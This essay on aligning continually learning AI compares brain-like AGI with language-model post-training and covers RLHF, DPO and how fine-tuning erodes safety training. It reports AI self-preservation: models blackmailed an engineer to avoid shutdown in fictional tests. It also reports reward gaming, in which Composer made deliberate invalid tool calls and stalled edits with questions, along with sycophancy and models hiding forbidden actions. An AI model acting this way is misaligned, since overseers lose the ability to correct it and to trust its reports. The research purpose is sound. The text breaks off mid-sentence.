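# Aligning a brain-like AGI that has no separate pretraining and post-training stages

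## Two ways to train an AI, and where its goals come in

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Most current methods were developed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and depend on the order in which those models are built. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text, then goes through a shorter stage of training that shapes its behavior. After that, the developer releases it and it stops learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of things people and human societies can do, will come from a different kind of system, one that learns from experience and reward as an animal does. It would start from random settings and never stop learning. Developers would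 have no finished model to adjust and no final training stage in which to adjust it, so it is an open question what could replace today's alignment training.

### The life of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network goes through a vast collection of web pages, books and code, predicting each next word or piece of a word. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would predict the same text better next time. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because nobody labels the data or gives rewards. The result is a base model, which has no consistent character and can plausibly continue almost any text, from a physics lecture to a stream of abuse.

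Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Some of this teaches skills, such as solving mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The alignment pass is the part meant to give the model its values and manners. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes pipelines that also include "midtraining", a stage that bridges the text of pretraining and the very different data that follows. Even in these pipelines, the model acquires broad knowledge before it is trained in how to behave.

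Then the developers freeze the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. Developers may collect such feedback and train a new version on it, but they do that separately and test the new version again. A chatbot that recalls a user's name from last week is looking it up in stored text. Freezing the weights prevents malicious users from teaching the model to be racist by praising racist answers. It also means that the model safety testers examined is the one people use until the next version arrives.

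### An agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is much older than chatbots, and in its older use it builds all of an agent's behaviour instead of adjusting a model that already works. Byrnes has in mind a variety called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, which is named after most of its parts.

The world model is the learned part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions, such as getting wet after jumping into a lake. It learns by self-supervision, as a language model does in pretraining. The actor proposes actions and plans. The critic, also called the value function, estimates how good a state, thought or plan is. The reward function is the code (in an animal, the circuit) that scores what happens to the agent. Programmers write the reward function, but the critic has to learn its estimates. The reward function cannot score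 events that have not happened yet, so an agent weighing a plan relies on the critic's estimate.

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes shows how the parts work together in a person. Reinforcement learning turns an innate drive such as hunger into an explicit desire, such as wanting lunch at McDonald's. The person then uses their world model to plan how to get it, and walks to the bus.

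The critic learns by a rule that in its simplest form reads

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the critic's current estimate for a situation, r is the reward that arrived, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the error in the estimate, and the rule moves V a fraction α of the way towards r. Suppose a robot's critic gives the charging dock a value of 0, while the reward function gives a reward of 1 for every visit. With α at 0.1, the value rises to 0.1 after one visit, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten.

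Working systems mostly use a version called temporal-difference learning, which also looks ahead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the one that follows, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The critic's estimate of the next situation's value now counts towards its estimate for the present one, so value spreads backwards from the dock to the corridor that leads there, and then to the door.

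Under the simple rule, only (1 − α)ⁿ of the starting estimate remains after n updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1 percent is left after 44 updates. A programmer could write a high value for honesty into the critic, but if the reward function gave no reward for honesty, ordinary experience would gradually erase that value. It would last only in situations the agent seldom met, or where something blocked the update. In this design, the agent acquires its goals from the reward function, a little at a time, for as long as it runs.

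### Brain-like AGI

People can invent language, science and technology from nothing and carry large projects through to the end, so human brains must contain some algorithmic tricks for doing this. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future system that does the same kinds of things by the same tricks. It does not need simulated spiking neurons, a scan of anybody's brain, a rerun of evolution or human drives. *Foom & Doom 2* classes it as a yet-to-be-invented member of the actor-critic model-based family. Byrnes expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero more than those of language models, though it would not be exactly like either. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games starting from random weights.

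This view divides the brain into two parts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes them as a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem starts out rather like a network with random weights and learns during the animal's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards. Byrnes offers this as a personal view, not as the consensus of neuroscience.

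Brains also learn continually, which means they never stop making lasting updates while in use. Byrnes considers this so central to how brains work that he thinks a brain-like AGI would have no basic distinction between training and deployment. In his example from economics, an agent has learned that demand curves usually slope down, so higher wages should mean fewer jobs. It has also learned that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. It works out a subtler view that fits both, and builds on that view from then on.

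A language model handles such a clash by two different processes, depending on when it turns up. If it turns up during training, the training algorithm changes the weights. If it turns up after release, in a document that a user has pasted in, the weights stay the same. Only the activations change, which are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes the text. A brain-like AGI would use the same algorithm in both cases, with the same lasting result. Byrnes counts this as a strong point in favour of continual learning as a route to AGI, because designers would have to solve the problem of figuring things out once instead of twice.

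The comparison slightly oversimplifies the brain. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* distinguishes working memory, episodic memory and changes to synapses as separate systems in natural intelligence, though their timescales overlap, with synaptic change running from milliseconds to a lifetime. So brains too have more than one way to retain a fact. But Byrnes's argument depends only on lasting change in the brain having no cutoff date.

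A company that built such an agent might still train one and then launch copies of it, because training the first to competence would cost a lot and copying it would cost little, much as with language models today. But every copy would keep learning from its own experiences after the launch.

### What the alignment pass would lose

The alignment pass depends on three features of how a language model is trained: human-like behaviour to select from, a final stage after which the model's values stay fixed, and a point when the model has its concepts but not yet its goals. A brain-like AGI would, by default, have none of these features.

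A model gets its stock of behaviour from pretraining, which turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that has seen "a" as the next letter in some context will output "a" in that context. Byrnes argues that people don't work this way. Someone who hears a sentence gets better at predicting sentences, but speaking takes motor commands, and whether people copy what they observe depends on whether they want to. For example, they take up skateboarding when someone they admire does it and avoid it when someone they despise does. A base model can already produce kind, evasive and cruel behaviour in recognisably human forms, so post-training only has to favour some of it over the rest. Byrnes calls this a "gentle thumb on the scale". Developers often add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to the one it started from.

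To show how much pretraining contributes, *Foom & Doom 2* gives admittedly made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase. Byrnes allows that this pattern could break down as developers scale up the last step.

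A brain-like AGI would have to learn its whole repertoire of behaviors from scratch through reward. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but this would not make it queue unless it already wanted some. A KL penalty would not help, because it would keep the AGI close to its starting network, which would be random and therefore incompetent.

Critics have replied that developers could add imitation to the training, as DeepMind did when it first trained the original AlphaGo on human games. Byrnes answers that a person who reflexively repeated whatever she heard Bob say would learn less than one who could ask what Bob meant. This is an intuition rather than a result, and a developer with a half-working system would have good reason to try the mixture. This first loss therefore depends on a design choice that nobody has yet had to make.

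The final stage matters because the model reaches users with whatever values the alignment pass leaves it with. A continual learner, by contrast, "becomes a different AGI as you run it", as Byrnes puts it. He compares it to a president who takes office determined never to become corrupt. The president can give the bank passwords to an honest accountant and keep meeting a level-headed friend, but has no sure way to control what he or she will want later. Similarly, an AGI that means well today will keep reading and having ideas, and these will include plans that its critic has never had to judge.

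An agent that never stops learning can also keep correcting its mistakes. The reward function scores each action after the agent takes it, so if the critic's estimate is wrong, acting on it should soon correct it. Byrnes names two exceptions: actions that nobody can undo, such as an agent permanently editing its own reward function, and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid an addictive drug.

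After pretraining, a base model's weights encode a great deal about what counts as honest, but the model has no settled disposition to be honest. Developers can therefore state what they want in terms the model has already learned. They would not have this opportunity with a brain-like AGI, because two learning algorithms, one updating its beliefs and the other its desires, would run side by side throughout its life. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, illustrates the difference with everyday examples. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it adds a desire.

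A brain-like AGI without a separate pretraining stage would have spent a long time acquiring goals before it had a usable concept of honesty. Its programmers would also have written the reward function before it had any concepts, so the code could not simply identify the agent's concept of honesty and reward it. Developers might try to add a stage in which the agent has concepts but no goals, for instance by letting it learn about the world for a time without reward, but the architecture does not include one by default.

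### Why ask about a machine that nobody has built

Brain-like AGI is hypothetical, so language models, game-playing programs and animals can provide only indirect evidence about it. Many researchers expect language models to reach general intelligence instead. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes expects that they will never reach it and that brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but is unsure about both ends of that range.

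Much of the disagreement is about what a model can learn while its weights stay fixed. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail at hard questions the books don't answer directly, because each new word of its reasoning requires another pass through the same weights, which still contain no knowledge of linear algebra. A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fifth. Commenters replied that a model can write explanations for its own later use, that reinforcement learning can teach it to write good ones, and that the activations stored from earlier text could then largely substitute for new weights. Nobody had run the experiment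 at the time of this exchange.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* falls between the two camps. It says language models lag people most in cumulative learning, but adds that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal, since language models have reached new insights without it. That is a reason not to assume that an AI that cannot learn on the job cannot do new science, and so not to treat brain-like AGI as the only route.

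The question is still worth asking, because the human brain shows that some algorithm of this kind works, and researchers are trying to find it. Language models could also lose the same features one at a time. According to Transformer, many researchers regard frozen weights as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale, but that there was immense pressure to make them do so, because users want models that adapt to them and businesses want models that improve from feedback. A language model that learned in this way would keep its human-like behaviour, but its training would no longer have a final stage.

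## How a language model is aligned after pretraining

Today's language models still get a final stage of training, which applies several methods in sequence. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then one or more rounds of reinforcement learning, with rewards from human preferences or automatic checks of the answer. All of these methods change how likely the model is to give each possible response. They differ mainly in who or what judges the responses.

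### Learning from examples and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts and good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those responses word by word. A base model that is asked to name the largest island in Indonesia may continue with more trivia questions, as quiz sheets on the web do. After training on enough examples in which an answer follows the question, the model answers it instead. This takes little data. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step in InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. After all the alignment steps, people preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

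Writing good responses is slow, and people find it easier to pick the better of two, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on such choices. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these picks. They usually assume that a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under this assumption, people choose a 73 percent of the time if it scores one point higher than b, and 95 percent of the time if it scores three points higher. Once the reward model predicts well, developers use it instead of human judges to score the language model's responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

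The reward model only approximates human judgement, which has faults of its own. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published research in 2023 suggesting that human feedback helps to make models sycophantic, because people like answers that agree with them. A language model under strong enough pressure will also find text that scores well and that nobody would want, such as the word "bean" printed over and over, which is Byrnes's example. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

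maximise E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. E[r(y)] is the average reward. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's own responses, and it grows as the two models come apart. The number β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

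π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the old model with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that depends only on that response's reward.

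Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to do without the reward model. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons by minimising

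−log σ(β·log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β·log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

where a is the response that people preferred. In theory this leads to the same model as RLHF. In practice, direct preference optimisation usually learns from a fixed collection of responses, while RLHF keeps scoring new ones that the model has just written. Hou and colleagues report that training on text from elsewhere tends to move a model further from its original behaviour than training on its own output does.

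In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, developers write down principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own responses to follow them. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses, and then an AI judge, instead of a person, compares pairs of responses for harmlessness. Character training applies the same idea to a whole personality. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one dataset for character training. Claude took a section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and invented a user with a hard problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It drafted a response, checked the conversation against the section and rewrote the response to fit. The finished conversations became training data.

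### A choice among existing behaviours

Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know an answer with probability p, and that admitting it earns Δ more reward than anything else it might say. The solution above multiplies the odds of that behaviour by exp(Δ/β). To bring it to 50 percent, training needs a reward advantage of

Δ = β·ln((1 − p)/p)

This comes to about 6.9β for a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1 percent, and about 115β for one that starts at 10⁻⁵⁰, the figure Byrnes made up for an untrained network producing a difficult proof.

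The gap matters because rewards usually have a limited range. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the largest advantage is 10β, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. That would raise the first behaviour from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. The second would rise only to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too rare for anyone ever to see.

Developers could lower β or drop the penalty, but the formula only describes where training would end up if it ran long enough. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a response only after the model has produced it and received a score. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1 percent appears about once in a thousand attempts. If the probability is 10⁻⁵⁰, a model making a billion attempts a second would take around 10⁴¹ seconds to produce the behaviour once, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

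*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this limit in a small simulation. The researchers used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, to train a toy policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. They varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the rewarded quality. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and less common when they correlated negatively. A trait that no available action displayed could not change. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, closely matched the results. In the equation's basic form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, or in this case reward, so a trait that does not vary cannot change.

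Reinforcement learning can still build behaviour from random weights if small steps are rewarded. A program that plays chess at random will sometimes beat another that plays at random, and can improve from there. The 10⁻⁵⁰ figure applies to a network that has to produce an entire proof before it gets any reward.

Another way around the limit is supervised fine-tuning, which supplies the desired response instead of waiting for the model to produce it. But it relies on imitation, so it would be of little use for an agent that does not learn to act by copying what it observes.

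### Where the good behaviour comes from

Byrnes's explanation of why chatbots mostly behave well starts from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that when a current language model does something competent, 99 percent of the reason is that a person would write something similar in that situation, and 1 percent is post-training. Byrnes derives the 99 percent from the made-up probabilities for the proof, so the figure is only illustrative. Imitating human behaviour also brings along the human desires and habits that produced the text.

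Byrnes sorts a base model's behaviour into three groups: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice until an opportunity for betrayal comes up, and behaviour that is grumpy, incoherent or otherwise unhelpful. RLHF removes most of the third group, but it can't separate the first two because they look the same to the person or network scoring them. Under the formula, training multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model. On this account, chatbots are mostly sincere because most people who write kindly on the internet aren't plotting anything, and RLHF preserves that ratio.

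Anthropic's research supports the part about human-like behaviour. Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Anthropic's *persona selection model* treats human-like behaviour as apparently the default for language models, although the company also trains Claude to be warm and conversational. Anthropic's *assistant axis* maps a "persona space" in the network activity of several models with public weights and identifies a pattern linked to assistant-like behaviour. The helpful assistant is one of many characters in this space, and models sometimes slip into the others. These findings fit the idea that post-training picks out a character, but they don't establish how that character would behave with real power.

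Byrnes also lists reasons why the inheritance is imperfect. The training text includes a lot of fiction, and a network may not generalise its behaviour to new situations the way a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made death threats, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training.

Brain-like AGI might not have to go without the human behaviour that language models inherit from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that if something like MuZero does return, developers will probably build a language model into it. Such a hybrid could keep some of that behaviour. How much of it remained would depend on whether the language model chose the actions or only supplied knowledge.

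### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If post-training only chooses among existing behaviours, a base model with enough attempts should solve whatever its trained version can solve. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each model got the same number of attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds.

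A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Training that raises the chance of success on some problems but makes the model's attempts more alike can improve its first answer and still reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Byrnes cites the paper's numbers but is unsure how far to trust them.

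Critics soon challenged the measure and then the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and is more likely to do so by luck when it gets many attempts. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models still outperformed the base models. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *ProRL*, ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

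*ProRL* used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model π₀ with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore limits only how far the model moves between resets, and a long enough series of small moves can take it far from the base model. If each round can multiply the odds by e¹⁰, then twelve rounds can multiply them by e¹²⁰, which is more than the 115β example requires. The model must still happen to produce something worth rewarding in each round, so there have to be intermediate steps.

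The two sides may partly be describing different lengths of training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys studies that divide reinforcement learning into two stages. According to a theoretical analysis it cites, the model at first overwhelmingly samples words it has already explored instead of the best ones, and stronger reasoning appears later. The survey also cites evidence that a small part of the change to the weights accounts for almost all the gain in reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to adjust the network more than rebuild it, though a small adjustment can still make a new ability possible.

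Byrnes's description fits a short alignment pass with a KL penalty much better than long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Byrnes wrote that people should worry more about deception if developers scale up this kind of reinforcement learning far enough.

### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training needs to produce good behaviour even in situations it did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues studied a case where it failed to do so. In fictional tests, Claude 4 and models from other companies, working as agents with access to email and other tools, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The researchers concluded that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In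 one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and tested how often it would blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size in tokens (pieces of words) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
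| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, without tools. This data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though it looked much less like the tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19 percent.

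Training on scenarios like the tests generalized poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, so a developer who looked only at that result would have thought the problem solved. But in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Some useful changes also take very little training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent trained its target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not worked on, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced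 researchers, who had up to eight hours. Half an hour of training may be enough to reduce deception in a network that has already learned what deception is, though it is hardly enough to teach the concept.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

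This is a broad judgement about models in use, while Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments on one family of fictional tests, so both can be right. Alignment training can improve behaviour in situations very different from the training data, but nobody can yet predict which data will achieve this. The Anthropic researchers found their best dataset by training models on many and testing each model on situations unlike its training. They could do this because each model stayed the same while they tested it.

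### Reward-seeking under heavier reinforcement learning

Unlike RLHF, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by whatever means the checker accepts. Early versions had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. *Foom & Doom 2* suggests treating this training as a tradeoff in which models gain competence but lose some sincerity. Byrnes thinks better environments would reduce the loss for the same gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether it can reach zero.

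The worry is that a model will learn to pursue the score for its own sake. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a reason this might happen. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so training reinforces it more often than a trick that works in only one coding exercise.

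This seems to conflict with another result from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that variety helps. They added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to chat environments meant to teach harmlessness. The model then improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, though the gain was small.

But training on varied environments should make a model generalize from whatever those environments have in common. The common element was refusing to do harm in the harmlessness environments, and it may be the presence of a grader in a large collection of coding and mathematics tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

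The problem would be harder for a brain-like AGI, because it would learn all of its behaviour through reward, and a KL penalty would only keep its behaviour close to that of its randomly initialised network.

### Alignment before post-training

Developers now start working on a model's values before post-training. In August 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in removing dangerous information about weapons from the pretraining data. In May 2026 it described "model spec midtraining", in which the model learns the content of its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, before it goes through ordinary alignment training. Learning the specification first improves how the alignment training generalises.

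Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, and only afterwards on chat. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet with a large enough set the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. When the researchers rewrote the documents as conversations, the model learned the facts less well. They think this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chat how to use it. The model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had not fully taken on the character described in the documents.

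Text can also teach bad behaviour in this way. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that training a model on documents that only discussed reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task properly, made the model more likely to hack rewards.

Pretraining and the alignment pass therefore already overlap, and a system without separate stages could in principle receive such material throughout its life. But if Byrnes is right about imitation, a brain-like AGI that read the same constitution would learn what its developers want without coming to want it.

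## Language models that go on learning after release

Some language models already keep training while people use them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that starts when Cursor releases a version and collects billions of tokens from people's work with it. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and replaces the old version with the new one if tests show it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may use several versions of Composer in one day.

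### A coding model that learns from its users

Coding models normally get their reinforcement learning in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Live training avoids this problem by using real people. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users, live training brought modest gains. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

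Composer also learned to cheat. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Training therefore made failures with valid calls less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

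Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward over code it hadn't written. This trick was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do, so a single conversation might look fine. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward function.

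Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more chances to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. When the model cheats, a simulated grader just records a high score, while a real user who wants working code will complain. These complaints should catch the kinds of cheating that users dislike, but not flattery, which users tend to reward. Even for the tricks that Cursor caught, people had to notice them and rewrite the reward function while the model was in use.

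Composer is still far from a brain-like AGI. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built the later Composer 2 and 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese language model. Those versions therefore started with the knowledge and human-like behaviour that pretraining provides, and live training removes only the final stage.

### The last-mover advantage

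Safety training normally benefits from being the last thing to change a model before people use it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the 2026 essay sequence Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning will remove it. Samuel Knoche's earlier *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a similar concern, pointing out that technical alignment research assumes frozen weights.

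The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that after six months, a continually learning model has different weights from the ones its developers evaluated. If it were updated as often as Composer at its fastest, it would have had almost 900 updates by then. This matters less if later training preserves the effects of the alignment pass. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing whether it does, mostly by fine-tuning small models that already refuse harmful requests.

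### Harmless training can weaken safety

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, and that as few as ten harmful examples can compromise it. Companies were selling fine-tuning as a service, so a customer could upload harmless data and get back a less safe model.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how further training affected refusals in LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that only sound alarming. Then they fine-tuned it on an ordinary task and gave it harmful requests again. The share of these requests it complied with, called the attack success rate, was 66 percent after training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46 percent after 10,000 programming exercises, and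 6 percent after 5,000 sentences from film reviews, which it had to label as positive or negative.

None of the three tasks rewarded harmful answers. Alssum and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learning a new task overwrites weights that an old task depended on. The training data no longer included the safety examples, so nothing stopped the new training from overwriting what the model had learned from them.

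A deployed model would go through many rounds of such training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three open models in four successive stages on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1 percent of harmful requests and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 3.2 percent. Their compliance rates averaged 36.7 and 44.2 percent across the four stages.

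Their explanation builds on earlier work suggesting that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Pretraining has the stronger influence because it uses vastly more data than alignment. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients, which required the biggest weight changes, moved the models furthest back. Many of these examples had very short target answers. An aligned model tends to answer a multiple-choice question in full sentences, so training it to answer with a single letter requires a large change, even though the letter has nothing to do with safety.

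These models are small, and the tests mostly measure whether they refuse harmful requests, which is only one aim of an alignment pass. The evidence is also indirect for a brain-like AGI, which would have no pretrained behaviour to revert to. If its early values faded, whatever its reward function was then reinforcing would replace them.

### How much of the damage developers can prevent

The obvious remedy is to keep practising the old lesson. In replay, developers save some of the safety examples and mix them into later training. Alssum and colleagues got their best overall results from a version called Dark Experience Replay, which also saves the aligned model's raw output scores. It minimises

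L = L_task + λ·‖f(x) − z‖²

L_task is the error on the new task, f(x) is the current model's output for a saved harmful prompt, and z is the aligned model's output for the same prompt. The number λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets.

Gradient projection uses the saved examples differently. A training step moves the weights against the task gradient g, and if g points partly opposite to the safety gradient g_s, the step makes the model less safe. The method then removes the conflicting part:

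g ← g − (g·g_s / ‖g_s‖²)·g_s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and g_s is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns most of what the new task requires, and if the step is small enough, its error on the safety examples stays about the same.

Both methods worked very well on harmless data. The table gives attack success rates in percent, including for runs where 10% of the new data was harmful.

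| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics, 10% harmful | Film reviews | Film reviews, 10% harmful | Code | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Replay needed only 250 safety examples for the mathematics and film review tasks, and it lowered performance on the new task by one to three percentage points. Projection did worse on the harmful data, where the new lesson directly contradicts the old one. Replay also made the models overcautious. In the runs with harmful data, they refused between 9 and 16 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

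Bach and colleagues tried to do without saved safety examples. They drop examples with unusually high or low error, measure the gradients of the rest, and train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. These are their average attack success rates in percent:

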